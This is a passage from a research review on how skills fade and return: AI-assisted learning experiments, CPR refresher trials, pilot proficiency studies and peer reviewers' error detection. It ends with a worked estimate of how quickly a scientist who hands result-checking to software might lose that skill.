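The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, as good as the hand-coders' average, while the 12 in the top three averaged 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more able or curious people who would have scored well anyway.

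The quiz also came minutes after the task. The experiment doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted a month or whether the AI group would have caught up after a few more projects.

### Experiments with students and other learners

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews experiments that tested people without AI after they had used it. Bastani and colleagues ran one of the largest, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better on practice problems, and their exam scores were not detectably worse than those of students who had practised without AI.

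The students were still learning the material, so the experiment mainly tests failure to acquire a skill. Because the researchers assigned the two versions at random, the experiment gives stronger evidence that the way an assistant helps affects learning than the programmers' habits do, since the programmers chose those habits themselves.

Barcaui found something similar over a longer interval. On a surprise test after 45 days, people who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than people who had studied traditionally. That result alone can't show whether the chatbot users learned less or forgot faster, but a brief withdrawal effect is unlikely to explain a gap at 45 days.

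In trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, AI assistance improved people's immediate performance but then lowered their unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions. The cause of this drop is less clear. Participants may have learned less from the practice, or they may have put in less effort once the help was gone. Retesting them after a few days without AI would help distinguish these explanations.

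Other studies found no effect or a benefit. In an experiment with 117 people, Yizhou Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on how much people learned or could apply elsewhere. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

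All of these experiments tested learners, so they provide little evidence about whether established experts lose skill. Fan concludes that none of the evidence supports a claim about the whole population in either direction. This is fair, because the trials are small and specific, and the large records of how people use AI at work rarely include a test of what they can do without it.

Observational data from two learning platforms suggest that some people who use AI fail to acquire skills outside experiments as well. On one platform, with 3.2 million recorded interactions, after ChatGPT's release students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores on supervised retention tests fell, while their unsupervised scores rose. On the other, a competitive programming site, signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill only among people who seemed to use it as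 a substitute for their own work.

### Losing a skill without noticing

The argument that automated assistants erode experts' skills is still mostly theoretical. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that AI may make experts lose skill faster and learners acquire less of it, without either group realising. An expert keeps a skill by using it, and an assistant may take over the part of the task that provided the practice. Her work remains good because the assistant is good, so neither she nor her manager has reason to suspect that she could no longer do it alone.

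*A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* uses the term "autopilot performance" for doing good work with AI help while learning little. This possibility is a good reason to test people without help, and the paper proposes such tests as one way to identify it.

Whether AI accelerates skill decay depends on who its users are compared with. Someone who works with an assistant will probably lose more skill than someone who does the whole job herself, but she won't necessarily lose it faster than someone who has stopped doing the job. She could if working with AI taught her habits that interfered with the old skill, such as waiting for a prompt. To find out, researchers would need to compare three groups of experts: one working unaided, one working with AI and one not doing the task.

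Evidence from aviation is mixed on the claim that people don't notice their skills fading. Most of the pilots in Ebbatson's study said their manual skills had deteriorated, but the pilots Gillen tested had overrated theirs. Someone whose mistakes are corrected by software without their noticing gets less warning than a pilot, who can feel an aircraft drifting off course.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) examines an accounting firm whose employees had relied for years on their software's automated functions. According to the paper, this reliance made both employees and managers complacent. Employees paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their competence and assessed the results less carefully. Their skills eroded as a result, and everyone involved could fail to notice.

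The firm's experience shows that the process Macnamara and colleagues fear is realistic in skilled office work, where employees remained accountable for the results. But a case study of one firm can't establish a rate of decay or cleanly separate employees who forgot how to do the work from any who joined later and never learned it.

### Whether checking the machine counts as practice

People who supervise software still think about the task. They may predict the software's answer, look for errors and correct them. One could argue that this is practice, perhaps better practice than routine work. For example, a radiologist who sees the software's marks on every scan gets constant feedback on what she missed.

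Whether working with an automated assistant keeps a skill in practice depends on what the person does before seeing the assistant's answer. Suppose an accountant used to classify 100 invoices a week and now reviews software's classifications, of which one in 100 is wrong. If she decides how to classify each invoice before looking at the software's answer, she still makes 100 decisions. If she only scans for anything odd, she may get practice on one invoice a week, and none if she misses the error. Deciding first, however, gives up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

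Fan explains that retrieving an answer, monitoring one's own work and correcting errors make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer. An assistant that removes this effort may also remove what made the practice useful.

In the programming experiment, four people had the assistant write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. Two people are too few to establish much, but the difference is what one would expect if engaged checking counts as practice. The people who also had the assistant do the checking scored lowest.

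The evidence is stronger for reversing the roles, so that the person does the work and the AI assesses it. In a trial with 968 participants, Kumar and colleagues had people practise empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. Their performance improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. The trial shows that AI can help people acquire a skill, but they practised the skill themselves rather than supervising a machine that did it for them.

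The Japanese colonoscopy results are the best evidence that experts can maintain a skill while working with AI. But the doctors also kept working unaided, so it isn't clear that supervision maintained their skill. In the flight-planning experiment, by contrast, students who alternated between a slide rule and an app lost nearly as much skill as those who used only the app during the middle sessions.

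Fan notes that none of the trials randomly assigned how people divided the thinking between themselves and the AI. Researchers assigned a tool, and participants decided how much work to leave to it. To test this directly, researchers would assign some experienced workers to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's and others only to review its output, then test both groups unaided several months later.

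## How quickly does a faded skill return, and how much practice keeps it?

People usually relearn a faded skill faster than they first learned it. An accountant whose software has classified her invoices for two years might need only a week of practice to classify them well herself again. The loss matters only if someone needs her to do that work before she has had the week of practice.

### Researchers who tested themselves

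Some of the longest breaks from practice on record come from early researchers who experimented on themselves or a few colleagues. Tatel describes several. In 1905, Swift had two people practise juggling two balls for 42 days. He tested both monthly for five months and again after 18 months, and tested one of them after six years. Swift also taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and retrained for 11 days.

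Hill learned to type in five months of daily practice. He measured how fast he could relearn it after 25 years without practice, and again after 50 years, when he was over 80.

These people typically did worse on their first attempts after the break than at the end of training, but they relearned the skill faster than they had first learned it. Swift, for example, saved 39 of his original 50 days of typing practice, or 78%. That figure assumes that he needed all 50 days to reach his final speed and regained it in 11. If he had stopped improving by day 40, the savings would be 72.5%.

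Studies of one or two people can't establish a general rate, and the tests gave the participants practice. Swift's jugglers had five monthly sessions before the 18-month test, and Hill had retrained halfway through the 50-year period. There was also no comparison group, so quick relearning may not be due to retained skill. An adult who returns to typing may learn quickly because he now knows how to practise, even if he has forgotten everything about the keyboard.

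### Fifteen years away from a moving target

A later experiment did have comparison groups. Ammons (1988), in *Long-term retention of a simple motor skill*, traced 13 men who had practised keeping a stylus on a small target on a spinning turntable in an experiment 14 to 18 years earlier, when they were students. They had practised for three eight-minute periods with five-minute rests between them, and Ammons had them repeat that schedule. The comparison groups, one of students and one of men in their thirties, were beginners who completed the schedule twice, a week apart.

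For the first eight minutes, the returning men performed much like beginners. After the five-minute rest, they jumped to the level of the groups that had been away for only a week. Anyone who had tested them for only five minutes would have concluded that they had forgotten everything. They didn't recover completely, though, because their performance fell off faster towards the end of each practice period.

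Ammons argues that the men had lost none of what they had learned, only the boost that people normally get from a rest between practice periods. That is a bold conclusion to draw from 13 people and one simple task. Whatever the explanation, the men regained most of the performance they had lost after eight minutes of practice and a short rest.

Other tasks take longer to relearn, but still need much less practice than they did the first time. Gawron cites a 1972 review by Gardlin and Sitterley, which found that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the original number of trials. Longer breaks require more retraining, as Neuman and Ammons found in an experiment with breaks of up to a year.

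A skill that returns quickly may not last. Harvard's engineering school reports that its researchers found fast relearning and lasting memory of a movement depend on separate processes. Memories that faded within a minute sped up relearning, even after nearly an hour of training designed to erase them. Memories that lasted more than a minute didn't speed up relearning, but they predicted what people retained 24 hours later. The study tested laboratory movements over a single day, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to a skill like typing.

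Refresher training does not always restore a faded skill. Tatel cites research by Henik and colleagues in which simple refresher exercises often did not adequately restore tank crews' skills. In a study of army personnel by Leonard, Wheaton and Cohen, refreshers improved performance on some tasks but not others.

### When relearning comes too late

Fast relearning makes decay fairly harmless when people know in advance that they will need the skill and have somewhere safe to practise. Pilots returning to ordinary flying are an example. In a study by Seltzer and McBrayer that Gawron summarises, commercial pilots' performance on a check flight kept declining until about five and a half years after they were certified. Yet they regained proficiency with only 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air. Private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours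 in the air.

A commercial pilot who flew for an hour every month for five years just to stay in practice would spend 60 hours to avoid about two hours of retraining. Based on a 1973 survey of army aviators, Wright similarly suggested that excusing aviators from flying and then giving them refresher training would produce better-qualified aviators at less cost than the usual flying programme. This recommendation rests on what the aviators reported, not on a test of the two policies.

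Quick relearning doesn't help when there is no time to retrain. Sitterley and Berge trained people to control a simulated spacecraft from launch to orbit, then tested them after one to six months. Performance improved after one warm-up run and was back to standard after five. Five extra runs are easy to arrange in a simulator but impossible during a real launch.

Nor does a cardiac arrest, since the rescuer can't practise on the patient first.

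### The months after a resuscitation course

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is the best-measured example of maintaining a rarely used skill. Hospitals require many staff to know CPR, few of whom use it often, and a manikin with sensors can measure the depth and rate of each compression.

In *Evaluation of Staff's Retention of BCLS and ACLS Skills*, Smith (1999) tested nurses at an army hospital in Texas. Some had trained in basic life support, which covers chest compressions and rescue breaths, and others in advanced life support, which adds further heart treatment. Smith randomly assigned each nurse to a final test 3, 6, 9 or 12 months after training.

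| | Passed after 3 months | Passed after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Basic life support | 63% | 58% |
| Advanced life support | 30% | 14% |

Most of the failures had already appeared by three months. The later declines are uncertain because only 103 nurses finished the study, about 13 per course at each date. The fall from 30% to 14% could be a difference of one or two people.

The quality of the training may matter as much as the time since it ended. All of the nurses had taken a course in the ten and a half months before the study began, yet 71% failed the basic test at the start. A year after the study's own training, only 42% failed. The nurses had waited no longer before the first test than before the one-year test, so the length of the wait doesn't explain the difference. They may have learned more from a course that began and ended with a test, or prepared for the one-year test because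 they knew it was coming.

Mokhtari Nori, Saghafinia and colleagues (2012) gave 112 nurses in Iran a four-hour CPR course, about half of it spent practising on manikins, and measured both their knowledge and their practical skill (*CPR Training for Nurses*). The last two rows of the table are calculated from the nurses' average scores.

| | Before the course | Just after | 10 weeks later | 2 years later |
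|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written test (out of 20) | 10.7 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 12.9 |
| Practical test (out of 26) | 5.4 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 9.6 |
| Share of written gain lost | | | 36% | 69% |
| Share of practical gain lost | | | 16% | 78% |

After two years, nurses scored 64% on the written test and 37% on the practical one, and Mokhtari Nori and colleagues conclude that they retained knowledge better than skill. But before the course the nurses already knew about half of the written answers and could do very little of the practical test, so the two losses are much closer as a share of what they had gained. At ten weeks they had lost more of their knowledge than of their skill, which fits the theory that facts fade before habits, but by two years they had lost more of their skill.

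Only 42 of the 112 nurses took the two-year test. The other 70 had moved to different hospitals, which is less likely to bias the results than if they had stayed away because they had forgotten the material.

Medical students seem to do better over long periods. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method*, a paper about training nursing interns, cites a study of 205 medical students whose average retention of CPR was 90% a month after training and 74% after a year and a half. It then levelled off, at 62% after two and a half years and 61% a year later. The study tested different students at each interval, and many had probably seen or performed CPR on hospital placements. The retention figures can't be compared directly with pass rates, since a student who retains 74% of the skill might still fail.

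People who resuscitate newborn babies lose the skill at a similar pace and regain it easily. *Helping Babies Breathe (HBB) training* reports that 99% of doctors and nurses passed a simulated emergency after their first course, 81% passed about seven months later, and 99% passed after a refresher. Those who failed the later test had not gone significantly longer since the course than those who passed (6.9 months against 6.5), so the exact timing of a refresher may matter less than having one.

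In *eHBB*, a randomised trial of virtual reality and video refreshers for newborn resuscitation, the ability to ventilate a baby with a bag and mask had declined after one month. At three months, the pass rate was down by 23% in the virtual reality group, 25% in the video group and 31% in the control group. By six months, these losses had shrunk to 15%, 21% and 27%. Since the control group also improved, the repeated tests may have served as practice.

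### Monthly, quarterly or yearly refreshers

If a skill has faded noticeably after three months, a yearly course will leave people below standard for much of the year. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 167 people to train every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months for a year.

In each session, people made up to three two-minute attempts at CPR on a manikin, with coaching and a display of how they were doing, and stopped once they reached an "excellent" standard. That standard required at least 90% of compressions to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest fully released after each one.

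| Time between sessions | Excellent CPR after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly training was clearly better than every other schedule. The differences among the other three are less certain because each group had about 42 people, so the gap between 26% and 15% is about five people. On this evidence, a hospital that moved from yearly to quarterly sessions might gain fairly little, at least by this strict standard.

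The monthly group had both more total practice and more recent practice, so the trial can't show which made the difference. This hardly matters to a hospital choosing a schedule, because monthly sessions with no more than six minutes of compressions each add up to little more than an hour a year.

Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, varied the time between practice sessions but kept the amount of practice equal. They randomly assigned 475 American nursing students to four sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart, and 396 finished. Each session began with a test without feedback. All the students held a current basic life support certificate, but their average scores on both parts of the first test were below the 75% pass mark.

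| Time between sessions | Compressions: first test | Compressions: fourth test | Breaths: first test | Breaths: fourth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 62% | 90% | 18% | 88% |
| 1 week | 55% | 88% | 16% | 85% |
| 1 month | 55% | 83% | 18% | 78% |
| 3 months | 60% | 81% | 23% | 68% |

The daily group took the fourth test one day after its third session, while the quarterly group took it three months after, so the daily students had hardly any time to forget. The apparent advantage of daily practice therefore doesn't contradict the usual advantage of spacing in first learning, where everyone waits equally long before the final test.

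The quarterly group is more informative about upkeep. Its average compression score at the start of each session rose from 60% to 69%, 72% and 81%, so each session added more skill than the students lost over the next three months. But the group was still below the pass mark for rescue breaths after nine months.

So the amount of practice needed depends on the standard. Quarterly sessions brought the average student's compressions above a 75% pass mark, while monthly sessions brought just over half of the people in the other trial to "excellent".

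A smaller trial seems to support longer gaps between training sessions. In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) compared training Brazilian medical students every three months with training them every six. Both groups had a median score of 98% at the six-month test, and the paper suggests that a six-month interval may be sufficient.

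That conclusion is too strong. The researchers took each student's best score from up to three attempts, and the students could see the manikin's feedback as they worked. At the start of the study, feedback alone had raised the median score from 60% to 95%. A student whose skill had faded could use the feedback to correct her technique and still score 98%. The trial also had only 43 students, many of whom had performed real CPR in the previous six months, and the researchers had planned it to detect only a large difference.

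Other research doesn't establish a single retraining schedule. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in CPR for children, found 21 studies, most of which used monthly or more frequent sessions. All of them supported regular retraining, but their methods and measures differed so much that the results are hard to combine.

### Doctors and pilots who return after a long break

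Most of these results come from students or staff who had just taken a short course. An experienced surgeon who has performed an operation hundreds of times would probably lose less skill in a year away.

The evidence on doctors is mostly about perceived skill and confidence. Tatel cites a 2018 study by D'Angelo and colleagues of trainee surgeons returning from research posts. Both the trainees and their supervisors thought the trainees had become less proficient at complex technical skills such as surgery. In a 2014 study by Braun and colleagues, military doctors returning from deployment lacked confidence in procedures they had rarely performed while away. The correlation between how much they had performed a procedure and their confidence in it was 0.64.

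The supervisors' agreement makes the first result more convincing than it would be from self-ratings alone. But neither study can show how much skill the doctors had lost or whether they had lost less than beginners would have. A trainee surgeon may also feel rusty because her classmates kept improving while she was in the laboratory.

Tests of pilots give a better comparison. Gawron describes a 1973 experiment in which Wilson had 15 naval aviators land on a simulated aircraft carrier. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than those who were still flying, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group. Aviators with more than 1,100 flight hours tended to do better than the rest. Experienced pilots evidently don't return as beginners, though with about five people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss.

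When lapsed pilots retrained, commercial pilots regained their proficiency in little more than half the time that private pilots needed. Commercial pilots usually have more experience, but they were also returning to a different test, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

Professional status alone doesn't protect a skill. In the newborn resuscitation study, 25% of physicians failed the test before the refresher, compared with 16% of nurses. Experience with the particular skill is probably what matters. Only 3% of the physicians and 5% of the nurses could ventilate a manikin effectively before the first course, so nearly all were beginners at it.

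### Does occasional use slow the loss?

Many people get an occasional chance to use a skill but no regular refreshers. A ward nurse, for example, might help at one cardiac arrest in a year. Tatel found that accuracy declined about 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly among people who had such chances during the retention interval than among people who had none.

A reduction of 0.06 standard deviations a month is large, since the average loss across all the studies of accuracy was about 0.08. It would leave a loss of only about 0.02 a month, and over a year the difference would add up to 0.7 standard deviations.

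But Tatel compared different studies, which had not randomly assigned participants to use the skill or not. Suppose one study retests nurses who sometimes use CPR at work, and another retests students on a laboratory tracking game. The nurses have practiced more since training, but they also learned a different task, probably trained longer and have more reason to remember it. Accuracy also faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, so some of the apparent benefit of occasional use could come from the kind of task.

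The true benefit could also be larger than 0.06 if some people in the comparison studies practised without telling the researchers. That practice would have reduced their skill loss and made the difference between the two sets of studies look smaller than it is.

Experiments within a single task also suggest that a little practice helps. In one by Grimsley, which Gawron summarises, army trainees learned to operate a missile launch control panel. Those who returned at four and six weeks got more right at six weeks than those who returned only at six weeks. The CPR trials are stronger evidence because they assigned the schedules at random and lasted longer. However, their refreshers were coached sessions with precise feedback, whereas someone who helps at a real cardiac arrest may never learn that her compressions were too shallow.

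Occasional use also seems to fall short of regular use. In 1967, Caines and Danoff compared military pilots who flew only to maintain their proficiency with pilots who flew as part of their duties. The first group had more deficiencies in everything from take-off to landing, and significantly more among those who had flown this way for at least two years than among those who had done so for less time. The worst problems came when pilots had to take in a lot of information while controlling the aircraft. The air force may have given flying duties to its better pilots, but that wouldn't easily explain why the deficiencies increased with time.

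### Confidence and tested skill

People who arrange their own refreshers have to notice when they need one. They can do this to some extent, as the returning military doctors felt least sure of the procedures they had performed least. Basing confidence on practice is sensible, since in a study of practising physicians by Gillett and colleagues, which Tatel also cites, proficiency at a skill correlated at 0.60 with how often the doctors used it.

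In 1973, Hollister and colleagues had private and commercial pilots make three test flights. According to Gawron, neither the pilots' ratings of their own skill nor their scores on written quizzes were related to how well they flew. Pilots who had been certified longer ago did perform worse.

The pilots did best on what they practised most, such as preflight checks and take-off, and worst on stalls and instrument flying, which they rarely practised. This suggests one reason people misjudge their own skill. A pilot who takes off smoothly every weekend regularly sees that she can fly, but doesn't find out how she would handle a stall.

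Occupational Health & Safety's *Nurses' ACLS, BLS Skills Erode Quickly, Study Confirms* (2008) reports that the nurses in Smith's study retained their theoretical knowledge even though many failed the practical test. A nurse who remembers how deep and fast chest compressions should be could therefore reasonably but mistakenly believe that she can still perform them correctly.

Confidence and skill can change separately even when people practise. In the Brazilian trial, Silva and colleagues asked students to rate their confidence at the start and after six months. Their confidence rose significantly for CPR overall and for releasing the chest fully, although they had released it well from the start and did not improve. Their compression depth improved by about a quarter, but their confidence in it did not rise significantly. This suggests that people can't tell very precisely which parts of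 a skill are strong and which are weak. It doesn't show that they overlook a loss, because these students had been practising.

Most of the same students (31 of 43) thought that people should refresh their CPR every six months. In the trial of four schedules, 21% of people who trained that often reached the excellent standard after a year, compared with 58% of those who trained monthly. If the students had set their own schedule, they would probably have trained too rarely for most of them to reach that standard.

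People who need a refresher may not seek one. Tatel cites research on motorcyclists who return to riding after a break. They ride less well than people who never stopped, but are less likely than other riders to take training. They may believe they still know how to ride, or they may not want to pay for a course.

People who wait to practice until they feel rusty will therefore often wait too long, especially if software corrects their mistakes before they see them. A fixed deadline for practice, like the recency rules for pilots, avoids relying on that feeling, but it treats people who forget quickly the same as those who hardly forget. A short test would show who needs more practice, as long as it scores the first attempt and gives no feedback until the end.

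## How fast might scientists lose the ability to check results?

Suppose a biologist who has analysed her own data for ten years starts using software to do both the analysis and the checking. She no longer practises verification, the skill of finding out by one's own work whether a scientific result is right. There appears to be no direct measurement of how fast scientists lose this skill, though one may exist in some field's literature. Any figure for her must therefore be extrapolated from other people and other skills, using assumptions that a reader may want to change.

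### The closest evidence

Recent papers on AI in research mostly discuss losing the ability to check results as a risk. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying scientists and their AI agents as one system, warns that overreliance may deskill scientists, especially junior ones. Part of its evidence is the experiment with programmers who were just learning Trio and so had no skill in it to lose. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) goes further, predicting that scholars will become unable to spot technical errors and that peer review will have to rely on reviews written by AI.

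*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) argues that people who took no part in producing a result can't reliably verify it. Its examples are a researcher who has never coded interview transcripts by hand and one who has never calculated a variance inflation factor, which measures how much the predictors in a regression overlap. Neither ever learned the task, but the biologist did hers for ten years, so the argument applies to her only if she has since forgotten how to do it. Peer reviewers also routinely check work they took no part in, though not very reliably.

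One study followed people as they came to rely on AI. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people answering each survey. By the third survey, 96% used AI daily. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 48% of the answers were right, and people's confidence that their answers were right was about 35 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Their confidence that they could prove an answer was about 14 points lower than their confidence that it was right.

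The study can't show that anyone's ability to check results declined, because it had no comparison group and never tested whether people could find an error in someone else's work. Still, people who trust answers they can't prove are a concern when others rely on them to check results.

Studies of medical staff test a skill closer to checking scientific results. Taylor, Reeves and colleagues (2004), in *Critical appraisal skills training for health care professionals*, randomly assigned 145 people to a half-day workshop on judging research evidence or to a waiting list, and compared the two groups six months later. This comparison can show whether the training helped, but not how much of the benefit had already faded. One trial with reviewers at a medical journal tested people twice after training.

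### Dividing checking into parts

Checking a result takes several skills. Researchers have tested skills similar to each of them, either after a break from practice or in people who had help from a machine.

| Part of checking | Most similar studied skill | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts and methods | Answering questions about a psychology or medical course years later | The test supplies the question, but a checker has to realise which fact matters |
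| Carrying out a derivation or statistical test | School algebra after decades; planning a flight with a slide rule | An exercise comes with its method, but a checker must also decide whether the method suits the data |
| Reading code or a protocol step by step | Reassembling a machine gun; the steps of CPR | A checker has the steps in front of her and judges them instead of performing them |
| Judging plausibility | Airline pilots keeping track of their position | Pilots usually find out within minutes whether they were right, but a scientist may wait years |
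| Noticing that something is wrong | Airline pilots with false instrument readings; doctors looking for growths in the bowel | A false reading conflicts with other instruments and a growth is visible, but a flaw in a paper may be something left out |

These skills fade at very different rates. Calculus students kept their algebra for decades, while the nurses trained by Mokhtari Nori and colleagues lost most of their CPR skills within two years. The biologist might therefore still be able to rework a derivation long after she stops noticing which ones need reworking.

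Of the skills used to check results, reading code or a protocol would probably fade most slowly, because the steps are written down, whereas a nurse or soldier has to remember them. Noticing an error would probably be among the fastest to fade, because nothing prompts it.

Even people who review regularly may be poor at judging plausibility. In a preliminary study presented at the Peer Review Congress, 45 reviewers of 12 articles dealt well with errors in the studies themselves (median score 4.5) but were much less aware of errors in the thinking behind them (median score 2). With only 12 articles, this is weak evidence that some checking skills have less room to decline because they are poor to begin with.

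Small losses in several parts of a skill can also add up. To catch a wrong statistical test, the biologist has to notice that it looks odd, remember the right one and carry it out. If she manages each step 90% of the time, she catches 73% of such errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each falls to 80%, she catches 51%. The true drop is probably smaller than 22 percentage points, because the calculation treats the steps as independent, and someone who remembers the right test is also more likely to notice the wrong one.

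No study has measured all five parts in the same scientists, but researchers have counted how many errors reviewers find in a whole paper. Those counts give a starting level for an estimate.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *The BMJ*. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three published reports of randomised trials. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

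Reviewers varied widely in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so a reviewer one standard deviation above average found about 4.5 errors and a reviewer one below found fewer than one.

These counts probably understate what *The BMJ*'s reviewers could do. They knew that the papers were part of a study, they weren't paid, and the topics were outside their specialities. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. But reviewers also miss a lot in ordinary work. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real trial reports, rather than papers with planted errors, in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting.

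If the biologist is like these reviewers, she starts from a low level, missing about seven in ten major errors before she has forgotten anything.

### What happened to trained reviewers

The same trial comes closest to measuring how error detection fades. Schroter, Black and colleagues (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004) randomly assigned reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training after the first paper. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

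| Major errors found | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

No group's average fell, perhaps because the third paper was easier or because the reviewers had learned from the first two. But the advantage of training shrank over about six months, from 1.01 errors to 0.66 for the package (a 35% loss) and from 0.83 to 0.47 for the workshop (a 43% loss).

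On the third paper, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after adjustment, and the article concludes that the benefit was no longer apparent. In the raw averages, however, well over half of the benefit remained. The people who stayed in the trial were also better reviewers to begin with. Those who completed only the first review found 2.11 errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

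These losses are close to what Tatel's average line for accuracy would predict. The line starts with a gain of 1.49 standard deviations, of which about 1.05 would remain after two and a half months and 0.58 after eight and a half. Between those dates, people would lose about 45% of the gain they still had at the first. In standard deviations, the reviewers lost only about 0.03 a month (0.35 ÷ 1.9 ÷ 6), well under half the average rate of 0.08. Their loss was near average as a percentage but small in standard deviations because they had gained only about half a standard deviation from the training.

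Short courses for reviewers generally achieve little. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. The trial therefore shows how the benefit of a day's training wears off in people who already know how to read a paper. The skills they gained from years of education may last much longer.

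### Three cases over five years

An estimate for the biologist requires a starting level, a standard deviation and a lowest possible level. The first paper gives a starting level of 2.58 errors and a standard deviation of 1.9.

Her score shouldn't fall below that of someone with no scientific training. We can't take that score from the trial's untrained group, because its members were experienced reviewers who had only missed the course. Nobody seems to have given these papers to people outside science. A careful reader with no training might spot one glaring flaw in every second paper, so half an error per paper is a reasonable guess. On that guess, she could lose the ability to find 2.08 errors per paper (2.58 − 0.5).

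In the no-use case, she stops checking altogether and loses accuracy at the average rate from the meta-analysis:

errors found = 2.58 − 1.9 × (0.25 + 0.078 × months)

In the partial-practice case, she still checks something now and then and loses accuracy at the slower rate for occasional use, about 0.02 standard deviations a month:

errors found = 2.58 − 1.9 × (0.25 + 0.02 × months)

The third case assumes that she learned to check results over many years and that her loss slows to a plateau, as it did for people who had studied Spanish or psychology. The height of the plateau is a guess. Calculus students kept nearly all of their algebra, and doctors who hadn't used their basic science retained about 40 to 50% of the students' level, so a plateau at 70% of her 2.08 errors is roughly in the middle. Half of the loss still to come happens in each year, which completes about 94% of it within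 four years:

errors found = 0.5 + 2.08 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5^(months ÷ 12))

| Months | No use | Partial practice | Long, spaced learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.58 − (1.9 × 0.72) = 1.21 | 2.58 − (1.9 × 0.37) = 1.88 | 0.5 + (2.08 × 0.912) = 2.40 |
| 12 | 2.58 − (1.9 × 1.18) = 0.34, stopped at 0.5 | 2.58 − (1.9 × 0.49) = 1.65 | 0.5 + (2.08 × 0.85) = 2.27 |
| 24 | 2.58 − (1.9 × 2.12) = −1.45, stopped at 0.5 | 2.58 − (1.9 × 0.73) = 1.19 | 0.5 + (2.08 × 0.775) = 2.11 |
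| 60 | 2.58 − (1.9 × 4.93) = −6.79, stopped at 0.5 | 2.58 − (1.9 × 1.45) = −0.18, stopped at 0.5 | 0.5 + (2.08 × 0.709) = 1.97 |

If she never used the skill, the biologist would fall to the level of an untrained reader after about 11 months. With partial practice, this would take about three and a half years. If her skill levels off, she would still find three-quarters as many errors after five years as she did at the start.

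The negative numbers come from extending a straight line too far. The fitted data end at 24 months, so the last row of both linear columns is little more than extrapolation.

A journal or laboratory usually depends on more than one checker. Suppose three people read each paper and find errors independently. Today, at least one of them would catch a given major error 64% of the time. After a year, that would fall to 58% in the plateau case, 45% with partial practice and 16% with no use. But reviewers tend to find the same errors, so all of these figures are too high. In the trial, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted its biased randomisation, so an additional reviewer would often have found an error that others had already caught.

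### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the no-use case and gives the result at 12 months.

| Change | Errors found after 12 months |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Monthly loss of 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Monthly loss of 0.06 | 0.7 |
| No drop at zero months | 0.8 |
| Starting level of 3.0, as on the third paper | 0.8 |
| Average share of the gain lost, instead of average standard deviations | 0.9 |
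| Untrained person finds no errors | 0.3 |
| Untrained person finds one error | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation of 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Skill lasts better than average by 0.65 standard deviations | 1.6 |
| Loss settles at a plateau of 70% | 2.3 |

Varying the monthly rate of loss within its confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.10 hardly changes the estimate. Whether the loss slows to a plateau matters most, since it moves the estimate from 0.5 errors to 2.3, nearly the full difference between a layperson and a practising reviewer.

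The second-largest change comes from the variation between studies. If skill at checking papers lasts moderately better than average (by 0.65 standard deviations), the biologist would find 1.6 errors after a year. If it were among the best-retained skills in the collection, she would have lost nothing. The average rate is known fairly precisely, but nobody knows whether it applies to checking.

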